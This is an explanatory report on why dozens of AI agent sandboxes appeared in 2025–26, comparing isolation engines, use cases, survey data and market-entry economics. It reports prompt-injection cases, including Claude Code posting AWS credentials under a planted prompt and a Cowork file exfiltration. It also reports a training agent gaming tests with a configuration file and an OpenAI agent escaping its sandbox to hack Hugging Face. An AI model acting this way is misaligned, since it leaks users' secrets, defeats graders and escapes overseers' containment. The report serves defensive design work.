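# Why so many AI agent sandboxes are being built at once, and what the duplication costs

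## Agent sandboxes and how many have appeared

An agent sandbox is an environment that limits what an AI agent's commands can reach on the computer running them. An agent is a language model that calls a tool (such as a command shell, file editor or browser), reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task.

Developers routinely ask coding agents to clone a repository (copy a software project from a site such as GitHub), install the packages it depends on, and run its tests. Most of this work consists of running code that the developer has never read, including the tests themselves and the scripts that many packages run during installation. The agent's model also reads the project's README file, where an attacker can plant instructions that the model may follow. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

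On an unprotected machine, all of that code runs with the developer's permissions. According to OpenAI's developer guidance, *Sandbox security*, code that an agent writes can use whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment has. So a malicious install script could read the developer's SSH keys (files used to log in to other machines) and send them to a stranger's server. It could also schedule a job that survives a restart, or probe other computers on the office network. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, an open scheme for scoring sandboxes, sorts the possible damage into seven kinds, including deleted cloud resources and programs that use up all the memory or disk.

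An agent can cause damage without any attacker. *Claude Code Sandboxing*, a blog post by the consultancy Develeap, describes a developer who asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to organise the packages in an old repository and approved the cleanup command it suggested. The command included the path to the developer's whole home directory, so it deleted documents, downloads and stored passwords.

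In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a ready-made prompt. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file that holds Amazon cloud credentials and post its contents to an outside address. Claude posted the credentials in 24 of 25 runs, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Because the instructions came from the user, the filters that guard the model had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the outgoing request or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach would have prevented the leak whatever the model did.

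The older safeguard is to ask the user before each risky step. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as they saw more. Running Claude Code's commands in a sandbox cut the number of requests by 84%. This partly explains the demand for sandboxes, since a developer can leave a sandboxed agent alone for an hour with less risk.

### Harness, engine and product

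A model on its own only produces text. The harness is the program around the model that calls it in a loop, provides its tools and decides which actions need permission. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, are both harnesses. A sandbox limits the files, network addresses, credentials and machine resources that the agent's commands can reach, whatever those commands are. Harnesses and sandboxes often come in a single download, which makes either harder to count.

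A sandbox relies on an engine, the software that isolates the code running inside it. E2B, a start-up that rents out sandboxes for agent-written code, uses the Firecracker engine. Amazon wrote Firecracker and runs its Lambda service on it (Prasakis, 2026, *SideKernel*). E2B's customers rent a product that combines the engine with interfaces, default settings and management tools. That product includes an execution runtime, the software that creates, runs, pauses and deletes the environments in which commands execute.

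A sandbox also has a policy, the rules about what code may touch inside its boundary. *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) describes three policy settings in Codex. One lets the agent read but requires approval for any change. The default lets it write inside chosen folders. The third, "danger-full-access", removes the file and network boundaries, so a user can have Codex's sandbox installed and get no protection from it.

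A sandbox with a sound engine can still have a gap in its policy. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, ran its code in a virtual machine that could contact Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs in order to work. An outsider reported to Anthropic that a malicious file in the user's folder could make Claude upload other files to those servers, into an account that the attacker controlled. The virtual machine was not breached, but the list of permitted addresses had let the data out, and Anthropic had to add a check on whose account the traffic was for.

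### Five kinds of isolation

Every program reaches files, the network and hardware through the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kinds of isolation differ mainly in which kernel the agent's code calls and how directly.

Operating-system rules are the lightest kind of sandbox. The agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the host machine's kernel, which refuses requests that break the rules. Claude Code's local sandbox works this way, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and the limits also cover any script or program that a command starts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that the sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list. The overhead is small because no separate system has to start up, but the agent's code could exploit a flaw in the host's kernel.

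A container gives a group of processes its own view of files, processes and network, but shares the host's kernel. Yolobox, an open-source tool, runs coding agents in a Docker or Podman container. These containers need a Linux kernel, so on a Mac they must run inside a Linux virtual machine, which Docker Desktop or similar software supplies.

A userspace kernel is an ordinary program that runs between the workload and the host and handles most of the workload's kernel requests itself, so few reach the real kernel. The best known is gVisor, which Anthropic uses when Claude runs code on the company's own servers in claude.ai, its chat product.

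A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, built to start quickly. Docker Sandboxes gives each agent one. Hostile code has to break out of the program that runs the virtual machine to reach the host, and that program is a much smaller target than a full kernel. But microVMs need support from the processor, and rented machines do not always provide it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran into this limit in August when he asked Claude to test a microVM sandbox called SmolVM. Claude was working in Anthropic's web version of Claude Code, which was itself running in a Firecracker microVM and could not start another virtual machine inside it, so Claude moved the tests to GitHub's build machines.

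The narrowest kind of sandbox is a language runtime, which executes programs in one language without giving them direct access to the operating system. Vercel, a web-hosting company, released one for JavaScript and TypeScript called Run SDK. A program inside it can call only the functions that the surrounding application provides. For instance, it could call a function that lists a customer's orders without having access to the database password. *Introducing Run SDK* (Kapoor, 2026) recommends Vercel Sandbox, a separate product, for anyone who needs an operating system or package installation. The developer's request to clone, install and test would fail at the first step in Run SDK.

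These five have no simple ranking from weakest to strongest. Prasakis treats a container as weaker than a microVM but leaves open how Seatbelt compares, since Seatbelt shares the host's kernel but that kernel also enforces its rules. The answer depends on the attack. A product's safety also depends on more than its engine. On a scale of 0 to 4, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* gives E2B 4 for isolation strength but 1 for handling credentials, which the agent can read. It gives nono, a tool built on operating-system rules, 3 for both. These are one person's scores and the community has not yet reviewed them, but anyone can check the difference in design behind them.

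### What the counts include

Four published counts give some idea of the numbers, and each one covers something different.

Prasakis, at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tabulates 22 sandboxes, including the author's own, SideKernel. Twelve give the agent a separate kernel, nearly always through a microVM. Seven share the host's kernel, four of them through operating-system rules and three through containers. Two rely on a language runtime, and Daytona, a hosting start-up, offers both containers and microVMs. None uses a userspace kernel. Prasakis places this burst of development in "the past year", an approximation based on the first public commit (the earliest published change to the code) of most of the 22. This is a reasonable way to date open-source projects, but it works less well for the three closed-source products in the table, and a first commit can come well before or after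 anyone could use the sandbox.

Prasakis started with a wide table in order to narrow it to sandboxes comparable to SideKernel, meaning ones that run on the user's own Mac, use a microVM and offer an interactive command line for coding agents. Six of the 22 met these criteria, including SideKernel itself. Another was VibeBox, whose only contributor published the first commit on 7 February 2026 and the last on 18 February. Prasakis could not get it to work on either of two Macs. Any count of repositories will include projects like that. In the Prasakis survey of developers, 26 of 68 agent users were running a sandbox, which suggests that the market has more builders than one would expect from the level of use.

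AInauten News' *Ask HN* (2026), a short summary dated 19 March, gives a larger figure. It reports that users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, counted more than 35 active projects from the previous year, but it names only six: E2B, Modal, Daytona, Capsule, Deno Sandbox and AgentFence. Four of those are also in Prasakis's table. The count is second-hand and hard to check without the other names, so it is better evidence of how crowded the field felt to programmers that spring than of how many projects there were.

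"Dozens" is a fair description of how many sandboxes have appeared. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* covers 26 products, and its announcement names 18 of them. Five of the 18 (E2B, Daytona, Docker Sandboxes, nono and Fly.io's Sprites) are also in Prasakis's table, so the two lists together hold 35 different entries. The overlap is small because the taxonomy includes coding agents with their own sandboxes, such as Codex, Cursor and Devin, and scores the local and web versions of Claude Code separately. Prasakis discusses the big model developers' built-in sandboxes but leaves them out of the table. Products that neither list names, including two from Vercel, bring the total to more than forty. A more exact figure would depend on whether to count coding agents with built-in sandboxes, and whether to count a project that its only author abandoned after eleven days.

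The count for harnesses is higher but less exact, because the term is used broadly. *Best of Agent Harnesses* (Alberts, 2026) ranks 110 projects in ten categories, with popularity figures from 21 June. They include 23 general frameworks for building applications, which Alberts notes are "not harnesses per se", as well as 16 testing systems and benchmarks, 12 plugins and command-line tools, and an entry that points to other people's lists. Eleven coding agents and 7 personal assistants, plus a handful of the development kits, best fit the definition of a harness as the program that runs the agent's loop. Some of those 18 agents and assistants are based on earlier projects. Crush began as a copy of OpenCode, and Roo Code descends from Cline.

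The list also omits Claude Code, though it includes several add-ons for it. The sandboxes E2B and Daytona appear under "Libraries and SDKs", so adding the 110 harnesses to the forty-odd sandboxes would count them twice. The entries range in popularity from OpenClaw, a personal assistant with 380,000 GitHub stars, to one of Alberts's own tools, which has none.

### Who launched what, and when

The launches with a known date fall within about a year.

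| Date | Sandbox | Builder | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Code's local sandbox | Anthropic | operating-system rules |
| 30 January 2026 | Docker Sandboxes, microVM version | Docker | microVM |
| 3 February 2026 | Deno Sandbox | Deno | microVM |
| 7 February 2026 | VibeBox | one programmer | microVM |
| March 2026 | OpenShell | NVIDIA | operating-system rules |
| April 2026 | Freestyle | start-up | virtual machine |
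| mid-2026 | micropython-wasm | Willison | language runtime |
| 25 August 2026 | Run SDK | Vercel | language runtime |
| September 2026 | Docker Cloud Sandboxes | Docker | microVM |
| October 2026 | SideKernel | Prasakis | microVM |

Model developers built sandboxes into the agents they were already selling. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it was publishing its sandbox's code and suggested that other AI companies adopt it. The other large developers have their own. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex turns its sandbox on by default, using Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a Windows equivalent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that the agent starts with no network access. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok Build also have native sandboxes. Anthropic itself now has several, using gVisor for claude.ai, operating-system rules for Claude Code and a full virtual machine for Cowork.

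Infrastructure companies already had isolation technology and found a new use for it in agents. At launch, Docker (2026) said it built its sandbox because operating-system rules interrupt the work and differ between platforms, containers fail when the agent itself needs to run Docker, and full virtual machines are slow and awkward to reuse. Docker had released an experimental version a few months earlier, and by September it also had a hosted version, covered in InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). The chipmaker NVIDIA made OpenShell open source at its GTC conference. OpenShell confines the agent with the Linux facilities Landlock and seccomp, and enforces the policy from outside the agent's process. Akamai, which runs a content-delivery network, sells a sandbox based on WebAssembly, a portable code format that many language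 runtimes use.

Two other large companies are already merging products. Cloudflare, an Akamai competitor, announced in October 2026 that it was buying Deno, eight months after Deno's sandbox went on sale. In harness software, Microsoft Agent Framework is to succeed both AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, though Alberts still lists all three separately.

The start-ups E2B and Daytona rent out sandboxes on remote machines. Daytona moved its code into private repositories in June 2026, so outsiders can no longer follow its development. microsandbox, backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, gives away a microVM sandbox for the user's own computer and sells a hosted version. Its website has eleven pages comparing it with alternatives. In the discussion on *Launch HN*, Freestyle's founder told programmers that they could build virtual-machine sandboxes themselves from open-source engines such as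 Firecracker. The founder said a provider becomes worth considering when a customer needs hundreds of machines in a short burst, or a complex feature such as copying a running machine.

Some people have also built sandboxes for themselves. In an *Ask HN* thread from 2025, a programmer complained that most of the available tools looked like proofs of concept and often depended on a single maintainer, which felt too risky for large projects. The programmer set up a custom sandbox to use until things settled. Willison, who in January 2026 ranked running untrusted code safely among the year's most important problems, has tried several approaches and released a small Python sandbox that runs on WebAssembly. Prasakis wrote SideKernel for a university course, with Claude as co-developer. When the Python tools company Pydantic released a sandboxed language called Monty early in 2026, Willison remarked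 that "everyone's building sandboxes for running untrusted code right now".

There are four views on why so many sandboxes have appeared and whether this is a problem. One is that different uses need different sandboxes, as with an agent on a laptop and a hosted service with thousands of customers. A more sceptical view is that sandboxes have become cheap to build and the market looks large, so competition produces more of them than users need. A third is that a variety of products is fine, but agents should share a common interface and a few well-tested engines. The fourth is that variety protects users, because a flaw in an engine that everybody used would expose everybody at once, though several of today's products already share an engine.

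## The view that different jobs need different sandboxes

Many programmers who build their own sandboxes say existing ones do not suit their work. Several explained why in ATechGuy's *Why are so many rolling out their own AI/LLM agent sandboxing solution?*, a Hacker News thread from January 2026. ATechGuy had seen people running coding agents in custom containers, virtual machines and scripts, and asked what existing tools lacked and what a "good enough" standard would look like.

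A user called varshith17 compared sandboxes with website logins around 2010, when everyone wrote their own. varshith17 thought the problem was simple enough for people to solve badly by themselves, but too complex for one standard to fit everyone. varshith17's copy of Claude Code needed SSH access but not `rm`, the command that deletes files, while someone else's agent might need to write files but not use the network. varshith17 said there was no "OAuth for syscalls" yet. OAuth is a common standard for giving one online service limited access to another, and syscalls are the requests programs make to the kernel.

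Another user, kaffekaka, found it simpler to write a short script and a Dockerfile (the recipe for a container) than to find and understand somebody else's tool. A coworker had generated a sandbox with a language model, but it suited only the coworker's operating system and neither of them knew the code. kaffekaka's own version also had shortcomings, but kaffekaka could at least be aware of them. A third user, verdverm, wanted to see and roll back an agent's changes, and built a tool for this on standard container software. One commenter objected to people building their own sandboxes at all and compared it to writing your own cryptography. The thread has only 18 comments, so it is better evidence of the reasons builders give than of how common each reason is.

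ATechGuy replied to varshith17 that operating systems already have suitable permission systems, such as SELinux, AppArmor and Landlock on Linux. verdverm answered that these are much harder to use than a ready-made login service.

Both were right, and they differed mostly in expertise. The Chinese AI developer DeepSeek gives each of its training sandboxes its own AppArmor profile, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Individual developers have more trouble with the rules. In *custom coding agent sandboxing with nono*, fingon complains that the built-in rules of coding agents "break often" and are painful to configure for each tool. One of fingon's problems came from keeping the Go programming language's build files in an unusual folder. Cardoso (2026), in *A field guide to sandboxes for AI*, explains that a strict policy must still allow system libraries, security certificates and temporary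 folders, and that programs fail in confusing ways if the policy omits one. So the builders needed an easy way to write and test rules more than they needed a mechanism for enforcing them.

### Four jobs compared

Cardoso treats a sandbox as three separate decisions: the boundary (such as a container or a microVM), the policy, and the lifecycle, which covers what survives from one run to the next. The table shows typical decisions for four common jobs, though real products vary.

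| Job | Lifetime | What persists | Network | Credentials | Main threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick calculation | one short run | nothing | usually none | none | hostile code in the snippet |
| Developer's laptop session | hours, often resumed | project files, packages, settings | package sites, the model's servers, local ports | the developer's own logins | the agent leaks or deletes private files |
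| Training or evaluation run | typically minutes, sometimes hours | everything during the run, little afterwards | set for each task | none | the agent cheats the grader or disturbs other runs |
| Hosted service for many customers | hours, with pauses | each customer's workspace | approved addresses only | short-lived and limited | one customer's code attacks another's |

For a quick calculation, the delay before the code starts matters most. DeepSeek's platform avoids it by keeping a set of containers running and passing each short task to one of them (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*). The cleanup afterwards is "best-effort". That level of cleanup is reasonable for a company running its own programming exercises, but a hosted service could not rely on it to keep one customer's data from reaching the next.

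On a laptop, the agent works among the developer's own files. Cardoso thinks a kernel attack is often less of a concern there than a planted instruction that gets the agent to read SSH keys or delete the home directory. Prasakis's SideKernel gives the agent access to the current folder automatically, because developers expect that from a coding agent, and Prasakis accepts that the agent may destroy anything in it. For a hosted service, Cardoso recommends giving the agent no access to host folders by default.

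Training has the most unusual demands. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training software adjusts the model according to its scores. For a coding task, each attempt needs its own sandbox. Huang and colleagues report that one DeepSeek job can request up to 32,000 of them. The median container lasts 17.4 minutes. About 90% of sandboxes use no more than 5% of the processor time they requested, largely because they are waiting for the model's next action, so it is attractive to put as many as possible on one machine.

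### Requirements that conflict

The more strongly sandboxes are isolated, the fewer fit on one machine. On a single machine, DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs without trouble. It uses containers for ordinary software tasks and microVMs for security-sensitive ones. It also puts the containers inside larger virtual machines, so they share a kernel with each other but not with the physical machine.

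Qwen-UI-Agent, a model that operates apps through their screens, needed up to 10,000 environments at once, and Android emulators based on virtual machines were a bottleneck. According to the *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026), its developers gave up some isolation by switching to Android containers that share the host's kernel, though they kept virtual machines for desktop tasks. A hosted service has more reason to keep that isolation, because a single kernel flaw could let one customer reach all the others.

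Developers want a sandbox that keeps their work, while graders need one that starts clean. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's sandbox service for training, which normally grades each solution in a fresh container. An earlier agent had bypassed the tests by adding a configuration file. The usual Git commands for undoing changes would not be enough to restore a clean state, because they don't remove installed packages or stop running programs.

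Network rules can also distort the scores. Yan and colleagues ran 500 reference solutions to a standard set of coding tasks under different conditions. Fifteen passed in some conditions and failed in others, and 11 of those failed when the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. Blocking the network is the safer default, but it can make a correct solution fail.

Strong isolation may also prevent some software from working properly. Developers cannot test native Mac applications in SideKernel, because it runs Linux, but a sandbox based on Seatbelt could allow this. The developers of the Beam model had a similar problem with gVisor, which does not match the Linux kernel exactly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes compatibility failures and "subtle behavioral bugs" in a growing share of their more complicated training tasks. The developers moved those tasks to microVMs and kept gVisor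 for the rest.

These conflicts rule out a single configuration for every job, but one product can still cover several jobs. InfoQ reports that Docker's sandbox now runs on laptops and in Docker's cloud with the same commands and the same kind of microVM. Such overlap is still unusual, according to Edera's *The Four Sandbox Markets*. The paper divides products by whether they are for development or production and whether the customer or a provider runs them. Edera sells isolation software for one of those four markets, so it has an interest in the distinction.

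### When a ready-made product is not enough

In *Sandboxing and AI*, security engineer Ashley Kingscote (2026) thinks the kind of sandbox needed depends on how dangerous the work is. Off-the-shelf products may be enough for coding agents on a developer's own machine, but cyber evaluations, which test whether a model can break into computer systems, need a "sandbox ecosystem" with monitoring at every level. Kingscote argues that building one's own is the best way to get enough control, and probably the only way to guarantee it.

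In one example of the easier case, a software team at the University of Cambridge chose a policy for its own needs without building anything. The team is trying out Docker Sandboxes for tools such as Claude Code. The university's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* explains which network settings the team recommends and calls the trial provisional.

The harder case became prominent after OpenAI disclosed an incident in July 2026. Prasakis recounts that during a model evaluation, an OpenAI agent system found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute increasingly tests whether agents can escape, and says that higher-stakes evaluations need more secure sandboxes.

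Even so, Kingscote's preferred design consists of existing components. It runs gVisor on Kubernetes, the standard software for managing containers across many machines, and adds two open-source tools, Cilium and Tetragon, that monitor and control activity through the kernel. For Kingscote, "building your own" means choosing these parts, connecting them and responding to what they detect. Kingscote's post is a practitioner's opinion and does not compare a home-built system with a bought one.

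Companies may also outgrow a product as their needs change. In *Sandboxes*, crystalxtang reports a conversation with an AI search company that first rented E2B's sandboxes to run untrusted code. Its later products needed longer sessions, files that persisted and more complicated coordination between tasks, and it eventually replaced E2B with its own platform, designed around its workloads. crystalxtang does not give the company's name, the cost of the change or the engine the new platform uses. The story is plausible, but it does not show whether the company needed new isolation code.

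The Amazon team behind Sandman first used the company's hosted code interpreter. The service offered one sandbox size, did not accept custom task environments, and by default allowed 1,000 sessions at a time. One set of training runs later needed up to 1,728. Even after the team obtained higher limits for starting sessions and running commands, bursts of requests to close sessions caused some attempts to time out. The team then built Sandman on its existing Kubernetes cluster and created 3.1 million sandboxes there in two weeks.

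Yan and colleagues also tested whether an existing open-source product could have done the job. They sent 10,000 simultaneous requests to Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project, and its default setup delivered only 1,124 usable sandboxes. When they spread the requests over time and retried failures, it delivered all 10,000. A tuned version of Agent Sandbox took 547 seconds, while Sandman took 308. In repeated runs without network protections, the two systems' total times overlapped, although Sandman delivered the first half of the sandboxes sooner. Sandman also ran individual commands faster in a separate test. The team tuned Sandman more than its rivals, so the remaining gap may overstate Sandman's advantage. Amazon had good reasons to leave the hosted interpreter, but it is less clear that it needed a completely separate management system.

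### What users find difficult

Prasakis surveyed users before building SideKernel. The 80 respondents came from the author's professional network, a Zurich start-up community and Georgia Tech's online groups. Of these, 68 used coding agents:

- 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox
- 7 (10.3%) had stopped
- 35 (51.5%) had never used one

A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandbox use to be lower among developers in general. But the survey may miss some sandbox use, because seven of the 35 people who had "never" used a sandbox said one reason was that their coding agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient.

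Among the 33 current and former users, who could select several difficulties, 8 had trouble with ports and networking, 8 disliked having to set up their tools, logins and settings again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulty. Among people who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 knew of no good options, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult. A more convenient product would help existing users, but most people who had never used a sandbox had not looked into it enough to be put off by inconvenience.

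Prasakis turned the three main difficulties into 23 tests and ran them on five microVM sandboxes for the Mac, including SideKernel. A sandbox passed a test if it had a built-in, documented way to do the task, even an awkward one.

| Sandbox | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
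| microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

Prasakis designed the survey, built SideKernel to address its results, and wrote and ran the tests, so SideKernel had an advantage. Two of its passes were on copying text and images between the Mac and a Claude session, which no other product passed. Prasakis acknowledges the bias and tried to limit it by setting the pass criteria before each round of testing.

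The three lower scores partly reflect different purposes. microsandbox and SmolVM are mainly for developers who control agents from their own programs, and Shuru is for an agent that runs on the host and sends individual commands to the sandbox. SideKernel's main goal was to feel like the developer's usual Mac, and none of the other three had that goal. This supports the builders' claim that a good tool for one job can be a poor tool for another.

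But all five products use microVMs, and the tests do not measure how hard they are to break out of. The products differ in file sharing, network controls, saved settings and login handling. SideKernel gets its isolation from Apple's Virtualization framework and uses a Linux kernel from Kata Containers, an established open-source project. Prasakis met a different need by writing a new interface around existing isolation software.

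### Whether different needs require new isolation code

The larger builders have done much the same. DeepSeek built its own platform because its training environments were growing in number and variety. The platform uses Firecracker for microVMs, QEMU (an older, general-purpose virtual machine program) for Android, and a modified version of Docker for containers. Huang and colleagues spent most of their effort on placing sandboxes, loading their files and sharing memory between them. Researchers can create any of these sandboxes through one software library, but they still have to choose the kind that suits the task.

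Willison (2026) did something similar on a small scale in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, with three prototypes that use different engines, one of them based on WebAssembly, but share the same protocols. The agents Claude Code, Codex and Pi can run commands in any of them.

Organisations with nearly the same job also choose different engines. *Scaling Agentic RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that Tencent runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for reinforcement learning with agents. Amazon's Sandman uses runc, the standard program for starting containers. Its developers decided against microVMs because they would have needed different machines or support for running one virtual machine inside another, and against gVisor because it only partly supported their network filter. So an organisation's existing machines and software can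 matter as much as the job.

Occasionally a new need does justify a new engine. Amazon's Lambda service had to run many customers' code in small virtual machines on shared computers. QEMU could run virtual machines, but it supports many devices, including obsolete ones, and each adds code that an attacker might exploit. Amazon's Firecracker supports only a few, as Cardoso explains, which makes it smaller and easier to confine. E2B and DeepSeek could then use Firecracker for their own purposes without writing another engine.

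There is therefore a strong case for building different policies, lifecycles and interfaces for different jobs, but a much weaker one for writing different isolation code. None of the recent builders covered here who name their isolation engine wrote it from scratch. They are not a random sample, but they include some of the most demanding users, who would have had the most reason to try.

Reusing an engine does not make the rest of a sandbox safe, because the new code around it also controls access. Tests of Sandman found two access problems, neither caused by runc, the engine it reuses. Early versions blocked some sandboxes from making outgoing connections but did not check who was sending commands in. An unrelated program on the same cluster could run commands inside those sandboxes, and could have changed a grader's files and the resulting score. The team fixed this by requiring a separate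 secret token for each sandbox. In the other case, all six sandboxes labelled as having no internet access could reach the internet, because the software that created them had not installed the block. The team fixed that by applying the label only when the block is in place.

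## The view that competition produces more sandboxes than users need

Many sandboxes use the same few engines, so differences in users' needs can explain only part of their number. The sceptical explanation is that companies have good commercial reasons to launch a sandbox even if users already have plenty to choose from. A sandbox is now cheap to build, earns fees whenever an agent uses it, and makes it somewhat harder for customers to leave the company that runs it.

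### Why companies keep entering

Open-source engines supply the hardest part of a sandbox for free. Şahin's *The Best Sandbox Providers for AI Agents in 2026* reviews ten hosted products, and at least four (E2B, Vercel Sandbox, Cloudflare's sandbox and Fly.io's machines) run on one such engine, Firecracker. Şahin works for Upstash and ranks the company's product, Upstash Box, first, so the verdicts are advertising, but the statements about engines are easier to check.

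AI-written code makes sandboxes even easier to build. Edera, which also has a product to sell, looked at sandboxes for developers' own machines and judged them "mostly vibecoded", meaning a language model wrote most of the code. Edera calls this impression anecdotal, but it fits SideKernel, which Prasakis wrote with Claude's help.

Companies that already rent out machines have less to build before they can offer sandboxes. Depot, which runs software builds and tests for other companies, launched sandboxes in October 2026 on the machines it already used for that work. According to Stolarz's *Now available* (2026), Depot developed most of the features for a service that hosts other companies' coding agents, then offered them to customers directly. The hosting company Railway did something similar in September, and its customers pay for sandboxes with the credit they already have for its other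 services (Railway, *Changelog #0308*, 2026).

Most hosted providers charge for running time, and a single developer pays very little. wal.sh's *Agent Sandbox Architectures*, a set of personal research notes, lists Deno's rates as about $0.05 per processor-hour and $0.016 per gigabyte of memory per hour. Upstash charges $0.10 for an hour of active processor time and nothing for memory. If an agent spends an hour in a sandbox with 4 GB of memory and keeps one processor busy for six minutes, Upstash would charge one cent, and Deno would charge about six cents for memory alone. To earn significant revenue, a provider needs customers who start thousands of sandboxes.

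Daytona has such customers. Nexithon Technologies' *Daytona's $1B Bet* (2026) reports that about 70% of the company's revenue comes from post-training, the stage in which developers refine a model after its initial training, often with reinforcement learning. Daytona's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew 25-fold from January to September, and its customers include Anthropic and OpenAI. In October, investors put $60 million into Daytona at a valuation of $1 billion (Kahn, *Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion*, 2026). But this revenue may not be secure, since DeepSeek and Amazon both built their own platforms for training.

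Modal, another provider, has grown even larger. Its announcement, *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* (Bernhardsson, 2026), came the same month. *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that investors valued the company at $15.75 billion, up from $4.65 billion five months earlier. Modal also rents out graphics processors and other computing, so these figures overstate the market for sandboxes, but they help explain why other founders want to enter it.

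Keeping a customer may be worth more to a company than the sandbox fees. OpenAI agreed to buy Ona in June 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona*, 2026). Ona, formerly called Gitpod, makes sandboxes that keep agents working after developers shut down their computers. OpenAI says Ona's technology will let agents run inside a customer's own cloud while OpenAI provides "the intelligence and orchestration". This does give the customer more control, as OpenAI says, but a customer who has arranged its permissions, logs and credentials around Codex also has a reason to keep using it.

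Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, was more open about wanting everything in one place. It bought the sandbox start-up Blaxel so that customers could train models, serve them and run agents on a single platform, with shared storage for training and sandboxes. Deno's sandbox offered a similar convenience on a smaller scale. One command could publish the finished program, but only to Deno's own hosting service, which wal.sh counts as lock-in for anyone who hosts elsewhere.

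The hold is not guaranteed. Depot's service works because Anthropic, OpenAI and the maker of the coding agent Devin all let customers supply their own machines. crystalxtang expects the cost of switching providers to fall almost to zero and cloud companies to take over most ordinary sandbox work.

### How competition can attract too many firms

Gregory Mankiw and Michael Whinston explained in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency* (1986) how a market can attract too many firms even when each one makes a sensible decision. A new firm counts all its sales as gain, including those it takes from rivals. Society gains little from the sales taken from rivals, but the new firm has still spent money to set itself up.

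A small example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose n firms sell identical sandbox time, and each decides how much to sell while taking its rivals' sales as given. The market price is a − Q, where Q is the total quantity they sell and a is the price at which nobody would buy any. Running a sandbox costs nothing, but each firm pays an entry cost, K, to write the software and find its first customers.

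A firm that sells the quantity q earns q(a − Q). It stops expanding when the price of one more unit, a − Q, only just makes up for the lower price on the q units it already sells. That happens when q = a − Q. All n firms are alike, so Q = nq, and each sells a/(n + 1). The price is also a/(n + 1), and each firm's revenue is a²/(n + 1)². Firms enter as long as this revenue covers K, so entry stops when:

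(n + 1)² = a²/K

The best number for society is lower. One more firm raises total sales by only about a/(n + 1)², because its rivals cut back, and buyers value each extra unit at roughly the price, a/(n + 1). The extra firm therefore adds about a²/(n + 1)³ in value and costs K. Welfare, meaning the combined gain of buyers and firms, is highest when these are equal:

(n + 1)³ = a²/K

When a²/K is 64, as in the table (a = 8 and K = 1), seven firms enter, though three would be best. The buyers' gain is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid.

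| Firms | Price | Profit per firm, after entry cost | Buyers' gain | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 18.00 | 27.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 20.48 | 26.72 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 24.50 | 24.50 |
| 8 | 0.89 | −0.21 | 25.28 | 23.60 |

The fourth firm sells 1.6 units, but the other three would have sold 1.2 of those without it. The remaining 0.4 units are worth 0.72 to buyers, less than the entry cost of 1. The firm enters anyway because it makes a profit of 1.56.

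Buyers do better with seven firms than with three, because the price halves. The firms and their investors bear the loss, since together they pay seven entry costs and make no profit. So if the sandbox market works like this, users have little reason to complain about the number of providers, at least until they have to choose one or leave one that closes.

When entry gets cheaper, more unnecessary firms enter, but the total waste falls. If AI-written code cut the set-up cost K to one sixty-fourth of its old level, 63 firms would enter when 15 would be best, but the welfare loss would fall from 2.5 to about 0.6 because each unnecessary firm would cost so little to set up. By this measure, a weekend project such as VibeBox wastes almost nothing, whereas a duplicate start-up with tens of millions of dollars behind it could waste a lot. The model includes only the cost of building, but an abandoned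 sandbox can also leave its users without security fixes.

The numbers seven and three come from the values chosen for a and K, so they are not estimates of how many sandbox companies there should be. The model also fits paid hosting better than local tools, many of which are free.

### When more entry helps

When products differ, the market can also produce too few of them. A firm with a new kind of product usually cannot charge each customer the full value they get from it, so it doesn't count some of the benefit to users when deciding whether to enter the market. Mankiw and Whinston showed that this effect can outweigh the effect of taking rivals' customers. For example, Daytona says it is still the only provider with a Windows sandbox. Someone whose agent must use a Windows program gains far more from that sandbox than from another Linux microVM.

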